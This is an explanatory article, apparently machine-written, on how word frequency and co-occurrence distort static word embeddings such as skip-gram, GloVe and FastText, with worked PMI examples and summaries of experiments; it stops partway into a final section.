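# Frequency and co-occurrence bias in word embeddings

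## What is a word embedding, and what counts as frequency or co-occurrence bias?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program computes these vectors from a large body of text, called a corpus, by recording which words appear near each other, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Simple arithmetic gives a score for how close two vectors are, and researchers use these scores for tasks such as picking out names in news stories and tracing a century of stereotypes.

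The scores depend on more than meaning. A few words make up much of any text, while most words rarely appear. Some words also appear repeatedly with the same partners, out of habit or because of what the newspapers happened to cover. Both patterns affect the vectors. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) use the term frequency distortion for the effect of a word's frequency on its vector. Co-occurrence bias is the effect of the words it appears with most often, beyond what its meaning warrants.

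### Counting neighbours

The idea behind embeddings goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". Suppose a reader who doesn't know the word reads that ongchoi is sauteed with garlic, served over rice, and has leaves that go with salty sauces. If the reader has seen "spinach" and "chard" in the same contexts, they can correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

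A program can make the same guess by counting. It takes a window of, say, four words on either side of each word in the corpus, and adds one to a tally for every word that falls inside. Two words that fall within the same window co-occur. The row of tallies for a word is its vector, with one entry (one dimension) for every possible neighbour. Here are three of the many thousands of columns, with counts that Jurafsky and Martin give from Wikipedia:

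| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

The two fruits have their highest values in the "pie" column and the other two words have theirs under "data" and "computer", although nobody gave the program any information about fruit.

Words can be close in two ways. "Wrote" and "book" often appear next to each other, which linguists call first-order co-occurrence. "Wrote" and "said" may seldom appear together, but they appear near similar words, which is called second-order co-occurrence. Comparing rows of the table mainly detects the second kind. Apart from any effect of frequency, a word's nearest neighbours also depend partly on the window size someone chose. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which a window of two words on each side made other fictional schools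 the nearest words to "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, while a window of five gave "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

### Length and angle

A simple way to compare two rows is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same columns. It also tends to be larger for longer vectors. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Frequent words appear near other words more often, so their count vectors are longer.

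In the table, the dot product of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 442 × 60, or 26,520, while the dot product of "cherry" and "information" is 40,716. The score wrongly rates "cherry" as more similar to "information" than to "strawberry", simply because the row for "information" has much larger numbers.

The usual remedy is to divide the dot product by the norms of both vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Counts cannot be negative, so the cosine of two raw count vectors is never below 0. By this measure, "cherry" and "strawberry" score almost exactly 1, "cherry" and "information" score 0.018, and "digital" and "information" score 0.996.

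Cosine similarity removes the effect of frequency on vector length. If a word becomes twice as common and all its co-occurrence counts double, its vector doubles in length but keeps its direction, so its cosine similarities stay the same. If frequency also changes the vector's direction, cosine similarity does not remove that effect, and much of the research on frequency distortion is about these changes in direction.

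### How uneven word frequencies are

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, and the hundredth a hundredth as often (Lestrade, 2017, *Unzipping Zipf's law*). The law is an approximation. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 English books, and the best version passed a statistical test on somewhat over 40% of them.

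For embeddings, the range of word frequencies matters more than the exact curve. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that "the" makes up about 5.89% of the words in huge English corpora, while "isotropy" accounts for about 3.47 in every 100 million. "The" is therefore about 1.7 million times as common, but each word gets one vector with the same number of dimensions.

The same paper uses an old distinction between types and tokens. A type is an entry in the vocabulary and a token is one occurrence in a text, so "perform natural language processing in a natural way" has eight tokens and seven types. Yokoi and colleagues drew fifty words from the vocabulary and fifty from running text. The first sample included unusual words such as "scintillation", "rubato" and "skookum", while the second included "the" five times. A training program processes running text, so it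 encounters common words constantly but has very little data on most of the words to which it must assign a vector.

### Correcting for chance, and overcorrecting

Raw tallies have an obvious weakness: "the" is near everything. A column for "the" therefore reveals nothing about a particular word, yet it holds some of the biggest numbers. In 1990 Church and Hanks proposed a correction in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. They compared how often two words actually appear together with how often they would do so by luck, given how common each one is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

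PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all word-neighbour pairs that consist of word w and neighbour c. P(w) is the share whose word is w, and P(c) is the share whose neighbour is c. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 word-neighbour pairs, and "doctor" is the word in 1,000 of them. Across all the pairs, "the" is the neighbour in 60,000, "hospital" in 500 and "stethoscopic" in one.

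| Neighbour | Pairs containing it | Expected with "doctor" by chance | Found with "doctor" | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| hospital | 500 | 0.5 | 20 | 5.32 |
| stethoscopic | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 9.97 |

By raw count, "the" co-occurs with "doctor" more than any other word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) correctly gives "the" a score of zero, because it appears near "doctor" exactly as often as chance predicts. "Hospital" appears near "doctor" 40 times as often as chance predicts, so PMI correctly gives it a high score.

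But the top word on the list, "stethoscopic", appeared only once. It at least has something to do with doctors. A misspelling or surname that occurred once, beside "doctor", would also get 9.97 bits, because the score depends only on the counts. In this corpus, any word with fewer than 25 pairs outranks "hospital" if it appears beside "doctor" a single time. If 10,000 different words occur once each, about ten of them will appear beside "doctor" by chance alone.

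Raw counts therefore overrate common neighbours, while PMI overrates rare ones. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), call this fault PMI's "Achilles' heel" and observe that a word's highest-scoring neighbours are often extremely rare words, which do not necessarily appear near other words of similar meaning. Church and Hanks knew that small counts made their scores unstable, so they ignored any pair seen five times or fewer. That cutoff, which they admit is arbitrary, would exclude "stethoscopic" along with any true associate that is merely rare.

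The correction still helps, as its effect on cosines shows. Suppose "anchor" also has 1,000 pairs, 60 of them with "the" and 20 with "harbour", a word as common as "hospital". If we ignore all other neighbours, "doctor" and "anchor" have a cosine of 0.9 on raw counts, though the only neighbour they share is "the". On PMI scores, with a zero wherever two words never met, the cosine is 0. Common neighbours turn both raw count vectors toward the same axis, and dividing by the norms doesn't change the vectors' directions.

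### Static and contextual embeddings

A vector with an entry for every word in the vocabulary is unwieldy and mostly zeros. Since the 2010s, researchers have usually learned short vectors instead, with between 50 and 1,000 numbers that have no obvious individual interpretation. Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), from the software package word2vec, learns these vectors by training a program to tell real word-neighbour pairs from random ones. GloVe fits vectors to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. FastText works like skip-gram but builds each word's vector from fragments of its spelling, so it can also produce vectors for words that weren't in its training text.

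These are all static embeddings: every word has one fixed vector, so the rodent "mouse" has the same vector as the computer "mouse". Contextual embeddings, which language models such as BERT and GPT compute, give each occurrence of a word its own vector based on the surrounding sentence. They do better at most language tasks, but static vectors are still in regular use, especially among people who study texts and societies. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes sociologists who use them to map ideas of class and others who trace the meanings of gender and ethnicity through time; *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) is a recent example. One vector per word is convenient for this work because a researcher can train a set for each period and compare them, though *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) warns that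 this works less well for words with many senses. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) prefers static vectors because their directions and neighbourhoods can be inspected directly. Engineers with little data or computing power also use them, and Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe for such users in *A New Pair of GloVes*, partly because the 2014 edition had no vector for "covid". Large language models use the idea too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* article points out that the bottom layer of such a model has a table of token embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word.

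### Whether the vectors use all the available directions

Cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors, so it discriminates well only when the vectors point in many different directions. A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads equally in every direction, and anisotropic if it is concentrated in a few. Formally, the covariance matrix of an isotropic set, which records how much the vectors vary along each dimension and how far those variations go together, is a constant multiple of the identity matrix. Yokoi and colleagues add a second condition, that the vectors have a mean of zero. Both conditions are necessary, because vectors spread equally around a point far from the origin meet the first condition but still point in much the same direction.

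The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures stereotypes by comparing cosines between word vectors. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) sampled 2,000 vectors from each of several models and computed the cosine of every pair. The average was 0.192 in GloVe and 0.997 in GPT-2, a contextual model from 2019. Two words picked at random in GPT-2 therefore look nearly identical by this measure, so a high cosine between two related words isn't evidence of similarity unless we know how unrelated words score.

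Frequent words tend to cluster in one region of the embedding space, so the mean over the vocabulary, which counts "the" and "isotropy" once each, can be some distance from the mean over running text, which counts each word every time it occurs. The choice of which mean to subtract makes a large practical difference.

### Four meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has four meanings in this literature. One is frequency distortion, which covers any part of a vector or similarity score that depends on how often words occur instead of what they mean. Both faults in the "doctor" table are examples of it, including what statisticians call PMI's bias toward infrequent events.

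Co-occurrence bias is harder to define, because an embedding learns about a word only from the words that appear near it. In Church and Hanks's results from 15 million words of Associated Press news, "honorary" tied for the strongest association with "doctor", at 11.3 bits, based on 12 co-occurrences. The association is real, but honorary doctors don't treat patients, and a vector that relied on it would reflect the news agency's habits more than the word's meaning. Whether an association counts as bias depends on the purpose. "Coffee" and "cup" occur together without being similar, so placing them close together is a mistake only if the system is meant to find things that resemble coffee.

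Social bias is a stereotyped association between a group of people and a trait or role. In Jurafsky and Martin's best-known example, which uses word2vec vectors trained on news text, subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest occupation is "homemaker". The vectors may be reproducing the corpus quite faithfully, which is a defect in software that ranks job applicants but is what a historian wants. However, Jurafsky and Martin also report that embeddings can exaggerate the stereotypes in their source text.

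The fourth use is purely technical and doesn't imply unfairness or error. A "bias term" is a number added for each word in a training formula and adjusted during training. GloVe has one for every word and one for every neighbour.

"Debiasing" can mean reducing any of the first three, so a successful debiasing method may do nothing about the problem a given reader has in mind. The three also overlap in practice. In the English Wikipedia that Valentini and colleagues used, "he" occurs about 11.7 million times and "she" about 3.5 million. The gap presumably has a lot to do with whom people write encyclopedia articles about, but in training it acts as a difference in frequency.

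## How does training write a word's frequency into its vector?

Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, each with up to a few hundred numbers that start at or near zero. The word vector is the one researchers keep. The context vector represents the word when it appears as another word's neighbour, and researchers usually discard it after training. The program reads the corpus and adjusts both kinds of vector at every word-neighbour pair. "He" occurs more than three times as often as "she" in English Wikipedia, so its vector gets more than three times as many adjustments, unless the software skips some occurrences.

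### Real neighbours and random ones

Predicting a word's neighbour exactly would mean computing a probability for the whole vocabulary at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with an easier task. For each real pair of a word w and a neighbour c, the program draws k random words from the corpus, the negative samples n₁ to nₖ, and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It tries to make this sum as large as possible:

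log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

Here w is a word vector, c and the n's are context vectors, and the dots are dot products. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so σ(w · c) is used as the estimated probability that the pair is real. The sum is largest when the real pair gets a probability near 1 and the random pairs get probabilities near 0.

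Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, write out what a single pair does to the word vector. Apart from a small factor that sets the speed of learning, the change is:

(1 − σ(w · c)) c − σ(w · n₁) n₁ − … − σ(w · nₖ) nₖ

Each update moves the word vector toward the real neighbour's context vector and away from those of the random words, in proportion to the program's error on each. At the start every dot product is near zero, so every σ is about 0.5. With five negative samples, the program therefore adds half of the real neighbour's context vector and subtracts half of each of the other five. Once the program can tell the real neighbour from the random words with near certainty, the word vector hardly moves.

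### The target for each dot product

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) worked out where these small moves lead. They collected every term in the objective that involves one particular word w and one particular neighbour c. The pair turns up as a real pair some number of times, A. It also turns up by accident, when the program draws c as a negative sample for w. If w has #(w) pairs, c has #(c) pairs and the corpus has |D| pairs in all, this happens about B = k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times. Writing x for the dot product w · c, the pair contributes

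A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

The derivative of this is A σ(−x) − B σ(x). Setting it to zero gives σ(x)/σ(−x) = A/B, and the left side simplifies to eˣ. Taking logarithms and putting the counts back in:

w · c = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

The first logarithm is pointwise mutual information (PMI), written in terms of counts. Skip-gram never computes PMI, but its objective reaches its maximum when every dot product equals the pair's PMI minus a constant.

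The table applies the formula to the "doctor" counts from the previous section, with five negative samples. It uses natural logarithms, so the PMI values are smaller than the earlier ones, which were in bits.

| Neighbour | Real pairs with "doctor" (A) | Expected negative pairs (B) | Target dot product | Weight on a small error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 300 | −1.61 | 50 |
| hospital | 20 | 2.5 | 2.08 | 2.2 |
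| stethoscopic | 1 | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.005 |

PMI divides out the frequencies of both words, so if a skip-gram model matched all its targets, its only frequency distortion would come from PMI's tendency to score rare neighbours too highly.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a learned bias term would normally absorb the constant −log k, but skip-gram fixes that bias at zero, so the vectors have to produce the constant themselves. A meaningless word scattered at random through a corpus has a PMI of zero with every other word. With five negative samples (k = 5), its vector still needs a dot product of −1.61 with every context vector, so the vector cannot be all zeros.

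### Where the derivation stops holding

Levy and Goldberg's result assumes that each dot product can reach its target independently of the others, which takes a very large number of dimensions. Their Wikipedia corpus had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, or about 36 billion possible pairs. Word and context vectors of 500 dimensions contain only about 190 million numbers, so the dot products can't all reach their targets. With five negative samples, the trained vectors fell 39.3% short of the best possible value of the objective at 100 dimensions, 36.0% at 500 and 7.1% at 1,000.

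The compromise favours some pairs over others, depending on their counts. A small error from the target adds loss proportional to the square of the error multiplied by AB/(A + B), the weight in the table's last column. An error of a given size on "doctor" and "the" adds about 10,000 times as much loss as the same error on "doctor" and "stethoscopic". The high target for "stethoscopic" therefore has almost no effect, which partly protects skip-gram from PMI's main fault. But all words share a single set of context vectors, so the model fits rare words' vectors against context vectors shaped mostly by common words.

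This weighting may also have benefits. Levy and Goldberg compared skip-gram with singular value decomposition, a standard method for compressing a table of numbers, which weights errors on all pairs equally. Singular value decomposition did at least as well as skip-gram on word similarity but worse on analogies, and they conjecture that its equal weighting explains the weaker analogy results.

Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, which no finite vectors can reach. Training pushes their dot product further down each time the program draws them as a negative sample, so the final value depends on the number of draws. In the "doctor" corpus, if two words never occur together but each appears in 1,000 pairs, the program draws them as a negative pair about five times in one pass. If each appears in only ten pairs, it draws them about 0.0005 times.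 Training therefore pushes the common words apart and leaves the rare words roughly where chance put them, although neither pair occurs in the corpus. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) report in *GloVe* that 75% to 95% of the cells in a co-occurrence table are empty, depending on the corpus and vocabulary.

### What GloVe's bias terms absorb

GloVe skips the guessing game and fits vectors directly to the logarithms of the counts. If X(i, j) is the number of times word j appears near word i, training minimises the sum, over all pairs that occur, of

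f(X(i, j)) × [ wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log X(i, j) ]²

The bias term bᵢ belongs to the word i, and b̃ⱼ belongs to the neighbour j. Pennington and colleagues started from a model in which the dot product equals the logarithm of the probability of seeing j near i, which is log X(i, j) − log X(i), where X(i) is the total count for word i. Since log X(i) is the same for every neighbour, they moved it into bᵢ, then added b̃ⱼ to make the two roles symmetric.

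Bias terms can absorb the amount by which a word's frequency raises all its log counts. If the biases equaled the logarithms of the two words' total counts, give or take a constant, the dot product would equal PMI. But training adjusts the biases and vectors together, and the objective depends only on the sum of the biases and the dot product, so some of this frequency effect can end up in the vectors.

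GloVe's weighting function f also brings frequency into training. A pair that occurs X times gets a weight of (X/100)^¾ up to 100 occurrences and a weight of 1 beyond that, so a pair seen once has a weight of 0.03 and a pair seen 20 times has 0.30. The cap keeps very frequent words such as "the" from dominating, whereas the basic skip-gram objective has no equivalent. The cap doesn't help rare words, whose pairs all have small weights and noisy counts. GloVe ignores pairs that never occur, so it doesn't push their vectors apart.

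In practice, the vectors retain a lot of information about word frequency. Mimno and Thompson trained GloVe on a Wikipedia sample and averaged the vectors of 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands. The rare words' vectors pointed away from this average, while those of the most common words clustered together.

### How far each vector moves

Even with a perfect objective, a word's vector needs enough updates to reach the maximum. In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News and the word vectors inside a translation model. They found that vectors for popular words, defined as the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary, moved twice as far during training on average as vectors for the remaining, rare words. Since all vectors start close to the origin, those of rare words were still near it at the end, while those of popular words had moved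 away.

The rare words also had poor neighbours. The words closest to "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far off. Gong and colleagues report that more than 90% of rare words' nearest neighbours were also rare. But the paper's definition counts 80% of the vocabulary as rare, so neighbours picked at random would be rare 80% of the time. Gong and colleagues propose the update count as the explanation for the pattern, but they didn't test this by changing how often words appear.

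Later work on language models supports this explanation but also complicates it. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined 339 copies of two open models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in training. They split the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100. In the most frequent group, the final distances between vectors did not correlate with the distances between their random starting positions. Most of the less frequent groups still showed traces of their starting positions, even though all 1,000 words are common.

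Frequent words moved less per exposure than rarer ones, so a word with ten times as many occurrences doesn't move ten times as far. This is probably because each step in the skip-gram formula shrinks as the program's errors shrink, and little error remains for a word that has already appeared a million times. Papadimitriou and Prince caution that the most frequent words are mostly grammatical ones like "the", so their data can't fully separate the effect of being common from the effect of being a function word.

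### Two theories of length

Two mathematical accounts make opposite predictions about which words have the longest vectors.

In *RAND-WALK* (2015), Arora, Li and colleagues imagine that text comes from a topic vector that drifts slowly through space. At each step, the probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the dot product of its vector v with the topic vector. Suppose the topic vector has length 1 and is equally likely to point anywhere in d dimensions. Its dot product with v then behaves like a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance ‖v‖²/d, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The average of e raised to such a number is e^(‖v‖²/2d). Probabilities must add up to 1, so the model divides by a total, Z, which the paper proves is nearly the same for almost every topic. The word's overall probability p(w) is then given by

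log p(w) = ‖v‖² / (2d) − log Z

The squared length of a word's vector therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and "the" has one of the longest vectors. Under the same theory, GloVe's bias terms stand in for the words' squared lengths.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on vectors they had trained on about 3 billion words of Wikipedia, excluding words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. The correlation between squared length and log frequency was 0.75. However, their training objective was derived from the theory and had no separate bias term for each word, so the vectors themselves had to encode frequency. The result is therefore better evidence that the theory is consistent with itself than that other embeddings follow it.

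The other account starts from Levy and Goldberg's formula. Undoing the logarithm gives

p(w | c) = k × p(w) × e^(w · c)

Now the word's frequency p(w) stands outside the exponential. A common word gets a high probability without needing a long vector, and the vector only has to record how the word's contexts differ from the average. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, proved that under this model

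‖w‖² ≈ 2 × KL(w)

once the vectors have been centred and rescaled to allow for the spread of the context vectors. KL(w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average PMI between w and the neighbours it actually has. It is near zero for a word that appears everywhere and large for a word with distinctive contexts. In a 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, "the", "in" and "and" had the lowest values, at 0.04, and "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, scored 10.31.

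Yokoi and colleagues generalized this contrast. Models that treat all words as equally likely beforehand, such as the random-walk model, give long vectors to frequent words, while models with word frequency built in, such as skip-gram, give them to informative words, which are mostly rare.

Yokoi and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction from the earlier proof, averaging over the general distribution of words instead of over the word's own contexts, but the two are approximately equal for small differences. Their theorem also assumes that a word has the same vector as a target and as a neighbour, which is false for skip-gram. The earlier proof doesn't need that assumption, so it is the better guide to skip-gram vectors. Yokoi and colleagues also give the constant in the random-walk formula as −2Z, while the original formula rearranges to 2d log Z. The constant is the same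 for every word, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the contrast between the theories.

Oyama and colleagues tested their formula on 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. For words that occur more than 1,000 times, KL(w) explained 83% of the variation in squared length, even without the centring and rescaling. With those adjustments, the fitted line had a slope of 1.38, compared with the predicted 1. They also warn that KL(w) is distorted for rare words. A word that occurs ten times can have only a few dozen neighbours, so its contexts look distinctive regardless of its meaning, and some of the apparent information in its vector's length is due to its low frequency.

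The formulas describe vectors that have finished training, but a rare word may not have had enough updates to grow to its predicted length. This could explain the apparent conflict with the finding that rare words stay near the origin.

### Planting artificial words

In ordinary text, frequent words differ from rare ones in meaning and in the variety of their contexts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of frequency. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, avoided this problem by editing a corpus of 482 million words from Wikipedia. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of a family of made-up words, SQUAD_1, SQUAD_2 and so on. The first replaced about half of the occurrences, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. The made-up words therefore appeared in the same sorts of contexts and differed only in frequency.

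They did this for eight randomly chosen words and for "the", and trained 100-dimensional vectors with CBOW, word2vec's other method, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. They used five negative samples and, to keep the effect of frequency visible, turned off the option that skips some occurrences of common words.

Within each family, the more frequent versions had longer vectors, and the relation was roughly linear. Direction also changed with frequency. As the versions of "the" became rarer, their cosine similarity to THE_1 fell steadily and their similarity to THE_18, the rarest, rose steadily. Noise alone would have scattered the rare versions in all directions. The other families showed the same drift over smaller ranges. This is direct evidence that frequency can change a vector's direction, and therefore its cosine similarities, when the contexts stay the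 same. The evidence covers only a few words and one training set-up, and Wilson and Schakel say that skip-gram and GloVe still needed the same test.

A second experiment held frequency fixed and varied the contexts. It used seven versions of each of eight words, with extra copies scattered at random through the corpus so that the share of noise among a version's occurrences ranged from none to all. Vector length fell roughly linearly as the share of noise increased. Vector direction changed only moderately until the last version, which was pure noise and pointed almost at right angles to the original.

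In these experiments, more frequent words had longer vectors when the contexts were the same. This fits the random-walk model, but not a model in which length depends only on how distinctive the contexts are. Words in noisier contexts had shorter vectors, which fits the information model. Neither model covers both effects, and because neither was derived for CBOW, the matches are only suggestive.

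The experiment also included a meaningless word, VOID, inserted at random until it made up 0.5% of the text. Its more frequent versions shared a common direction and had a length of about 2.5. The rarer versions pointed in unrelated directions, which Wilson and Schakel attributed to too few samples. They were surprised that pure noise didn't produce a vector of zero length. The −log k term probably explains this, because negative sampling without a bias term requires a non-zero vector even for a word that carries no information.

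### Skip-gram's narrow cone

Mimno and Thompson found that the same constant affects the whole vocabulary. They trained 50-dimensional skip-gram vectors on a Wikipedia sample with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words. The word vectors formed a narrow cone around their average, and the context vectors pointed almost exactly the opposite way. Almost every dot product between a word vector and a context vector was negative. GloVe's context vectors, by contrast, were close to noisy copies of its word vectors.

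They trace the cone to the early stages of training, when all dot products are near zero and the model's error is equally large for real and random pairs. With five negative samples, each word vector is pushed away from five context vectors for every one it is pulled toward. The word and context vectors therefore separate first, and the pull between real neighbours sets their finer positions later. As the number of negative samples rose from 1 to 15, with ten runs per setting, the vectors aligned more strongly with their average. Window size and the number of dimensions had much weaker effects.

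Frequency affects a word's position in the cone, though in a more complicated way than in GloVe. After Mimno and Thompson scaled all the vectors to the same length, the rarest and most common words were closest to the central axis, and words of medium frequency were furthest from it. Any two vectors near the axis have a high cosine similarity, so two very rare words can look similar even if their meanings are unrelated.

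The cone does little harm to scores on the usual benchmarks, which compare the vectors' similarity scores with human ratings. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector lowered the correlation on SimLex from 0.283 to 0.271 and raised it on MEN from 0.556 to 0.575.

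## Is the frequency effect an artefact or a fact about language?

The artificial-word experiments show that frequency alone can change a vector's direction. Across a whole vocabulary, the effect of frequency is harder to isolate, because common words differ from rare ones in more than their counts. In the Wikipedia text that Wilson and Schakel used, words that occur more than a million times include "has", "its" and "but". Words that occur about 10,000 times include "liberty" and "muscles", and the rarest include names such as "yewell". If the vectors of common words resemble each other, the training method may have made them alike, or people may use those words in similar ways.

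### Signs of frequency in finished vectors

Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, tested whether a simple classifier could identify rare words from their vectors in six kinds of static embedding, all built from Wikipedia text of about the same date. They rescaled every vector to the same length in case rare words had shorter ones. The classifier labelled each word rare or frequent using a weighted sum of its vector's 50 entries. They moved the boundary between the two labels from 100 occurrences up to 50,000 and trained a new classifier each time.

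A classifier could tell common words from rare ones better than chance with every method's vectors. With GloVe vectors it was almost always right when the boundary between rare and common was 1,000 occurrences or fewer, even though GloVe has bias terms that can absorb frequency. CBOW vectors contained much less information about frequency, yet CBOW and GloVe had the best scores on similarity and analogy tests. Both methods learned from the same text, so Schnabel and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between methods can't come from the language. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what causes the frequency effect that all the methods share. GloVe might also be recording a real property of common words that CBOW discards.

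They also looked up the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word in WordSim-353, a standard set of word pairs with human similarity ratings. In the vectors they plotted, which came from the C&W neural network, closer neighbours tended to be more common words. Cosine similarity therefore favoured common words to some extent, whatever the query.

In the word2vec vectors that Gong and colleagues studied, by contrast, popular words were among rare words' neighbours only about half as often as chance predicts. Over 30% of the rare words were forms of popular words with a different part of speech, and about 10% contained a hyphen, which usually joins two popular words. More than half were nouns, such as the names of small companies and cities. Most of these words have an obvious popular relative, so one would expect to find them near it. But Gong and colleagues picked the expected neighbours by hand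 and didn't measure how far a typical rare word was from its relatives.

The frequency effect also appears without neural training. Wartena (2014), in *On the effect of word frequency on distributional similarity*, scored 10,000 random word pairs with several ways of weighting and comparing co-occurrence counts. Frequency largely determined the scores of every method except the one that compressed the counts with singular value decomposition. These methods have no gradual updates, so the small number of updates that rare words receive can't be the only cause. Wartena also tried to separate synonyms from unrelated pairs, and correcting for frequency improved the results with every similarity measure. If the frequency part of the scores had mostly reflected meaning, the correction should have made the results worse.

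*Distributional Similarity of Words with Different Frequencies* makes one such correction to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two words' context distributions differ. It models the divergence expected from the two words' frequencies, then scores the pair by how far its actual divergence departs from that.

### Training on shuffled text

These observations all come from ordinary text, where frequency and meaning are correlated. Valentini and colleagues removed the meaning. They started with the English Wikipedia of April 2021 and dropped articles of fewer than 50 words, leaving 1.2 billion tokens. They trained 300-dimensional vectors with skip-gram, GloVe and FastText, using a window of ten words and excluding words with fewer than 100 occurrences. Then they grouped the vocabulary by the logarithm of frequency. For each combination of two groups, they drew 500 random word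 pairs and averaged their cosine similarities. This produced a heatmap for each method, with one cell per combination.

On the ordinary text, all three methods gave the highest average similarity to pairs of high-frequency words. GloVe's heatmap also showed moderate to high similarity between words of about the same frequency, at every frequency level, and low similarity between words of very different frequency, such as one with a million occurrences and one with a hundred.

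Next they shuffled the tokens across the whole corpus and trained again. In the shuffled corpus, "the" is as common as before, but "doctor" appears beside "hospital" only as often as chance predicts. No pair of words has more in common than any other, so every cell of the heatmap should have the same value.

Even after the shuffle, all three methods gave high similarities between words with about 10,000 occurrences or more, and the scores fell elsewhere in the grid in a different pattern for each method. Valentini and colleagues repeated the shuffle four more times and got the same qualitative result. They also replaced cosine similarity with a score based on the straight-line distance between vectors, which depended on frequency too.

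They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on 100 words from each frequency group. In skip-gram vectors trained on the ordinary text, the groups separated by frequency along the top two directions. (Some corrections delete such directions.) The separation was stronger in vectors trained on the shuffled text. Apparently, training tends to arrange words by frequency, and real contexts weaken that arrangement.

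The skip-gram heatmap also changed with each epoch (a pass through the shuffled corpus). After one epoch, the rare words were relatively similar to each other. After the last, they were less similar to each other than the frequent words, and frequency accounted for more of the variation in the vectors than anything else. Valentini and colleagues suggest that rare words looked alike early on because their vectors had barely moved from their starting positions.

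That explanation is doubtful. Skip-gram vectors normally start at random points around the origin, and two random vectors in 300 dimensions are almost at right angles, so vectors that stayed where they started would have cosines near zero. A more likely cause is the early push away from the negative samples, which is similar for every word. The starting vectors are also tiny (in Oyama and colleagues' set-up, each entry is within 0.5/300 of zero), so a few pushes in the same direction could outweigh the random start.

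Something similar happens in language models. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the distances between token vectors steadily came to match the differences between the tokens' frequency ranks more closely throughout training.

### Seventy-eight settings and a control

The choice of settings could have caused the pattern, so Valentini and colleagues retrained on the shuffled corpus with many other settings. They tried windows of 2, 5 and 10 words, with and without adding each word's context vector to its word vector. For skip-gram and FastText, they also used 1, 5 or 15 negative samples, drawn in proportion to either word frequency or word frequency raised to the power 0.75, which makes rare words more likely to be drawn. This gave 6 combinations for GloVe and 36 each for skip-gram and FastText.

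For each setting, they used the root mean squared error to measure how far the heatmap's cells were from the overall average. Random variation between word pairs would make this number slightly larger than zero even without a frequency effect, so as a control they randomly reassigned the cosines to the word pairs and computed it again. The control values were low, and the actual values were clearly higher in all 78 settings.

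In a regression, no setting reliably strengthened or weakened the effect on cosine similarity, but adding the context vectors strengthened it for straight-line distance. The results therefore don't identify a window or number of negative samples that would avoid the distortion. However, the tests didn't vary the number of dimensions or epochs, and because every run used shuffled text, they don't show how much these settings matter in ordinary text.

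### Why random text still produces a pattern

One possible explanation comes from skip-gram's objective. It is inferred entirely from established results, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

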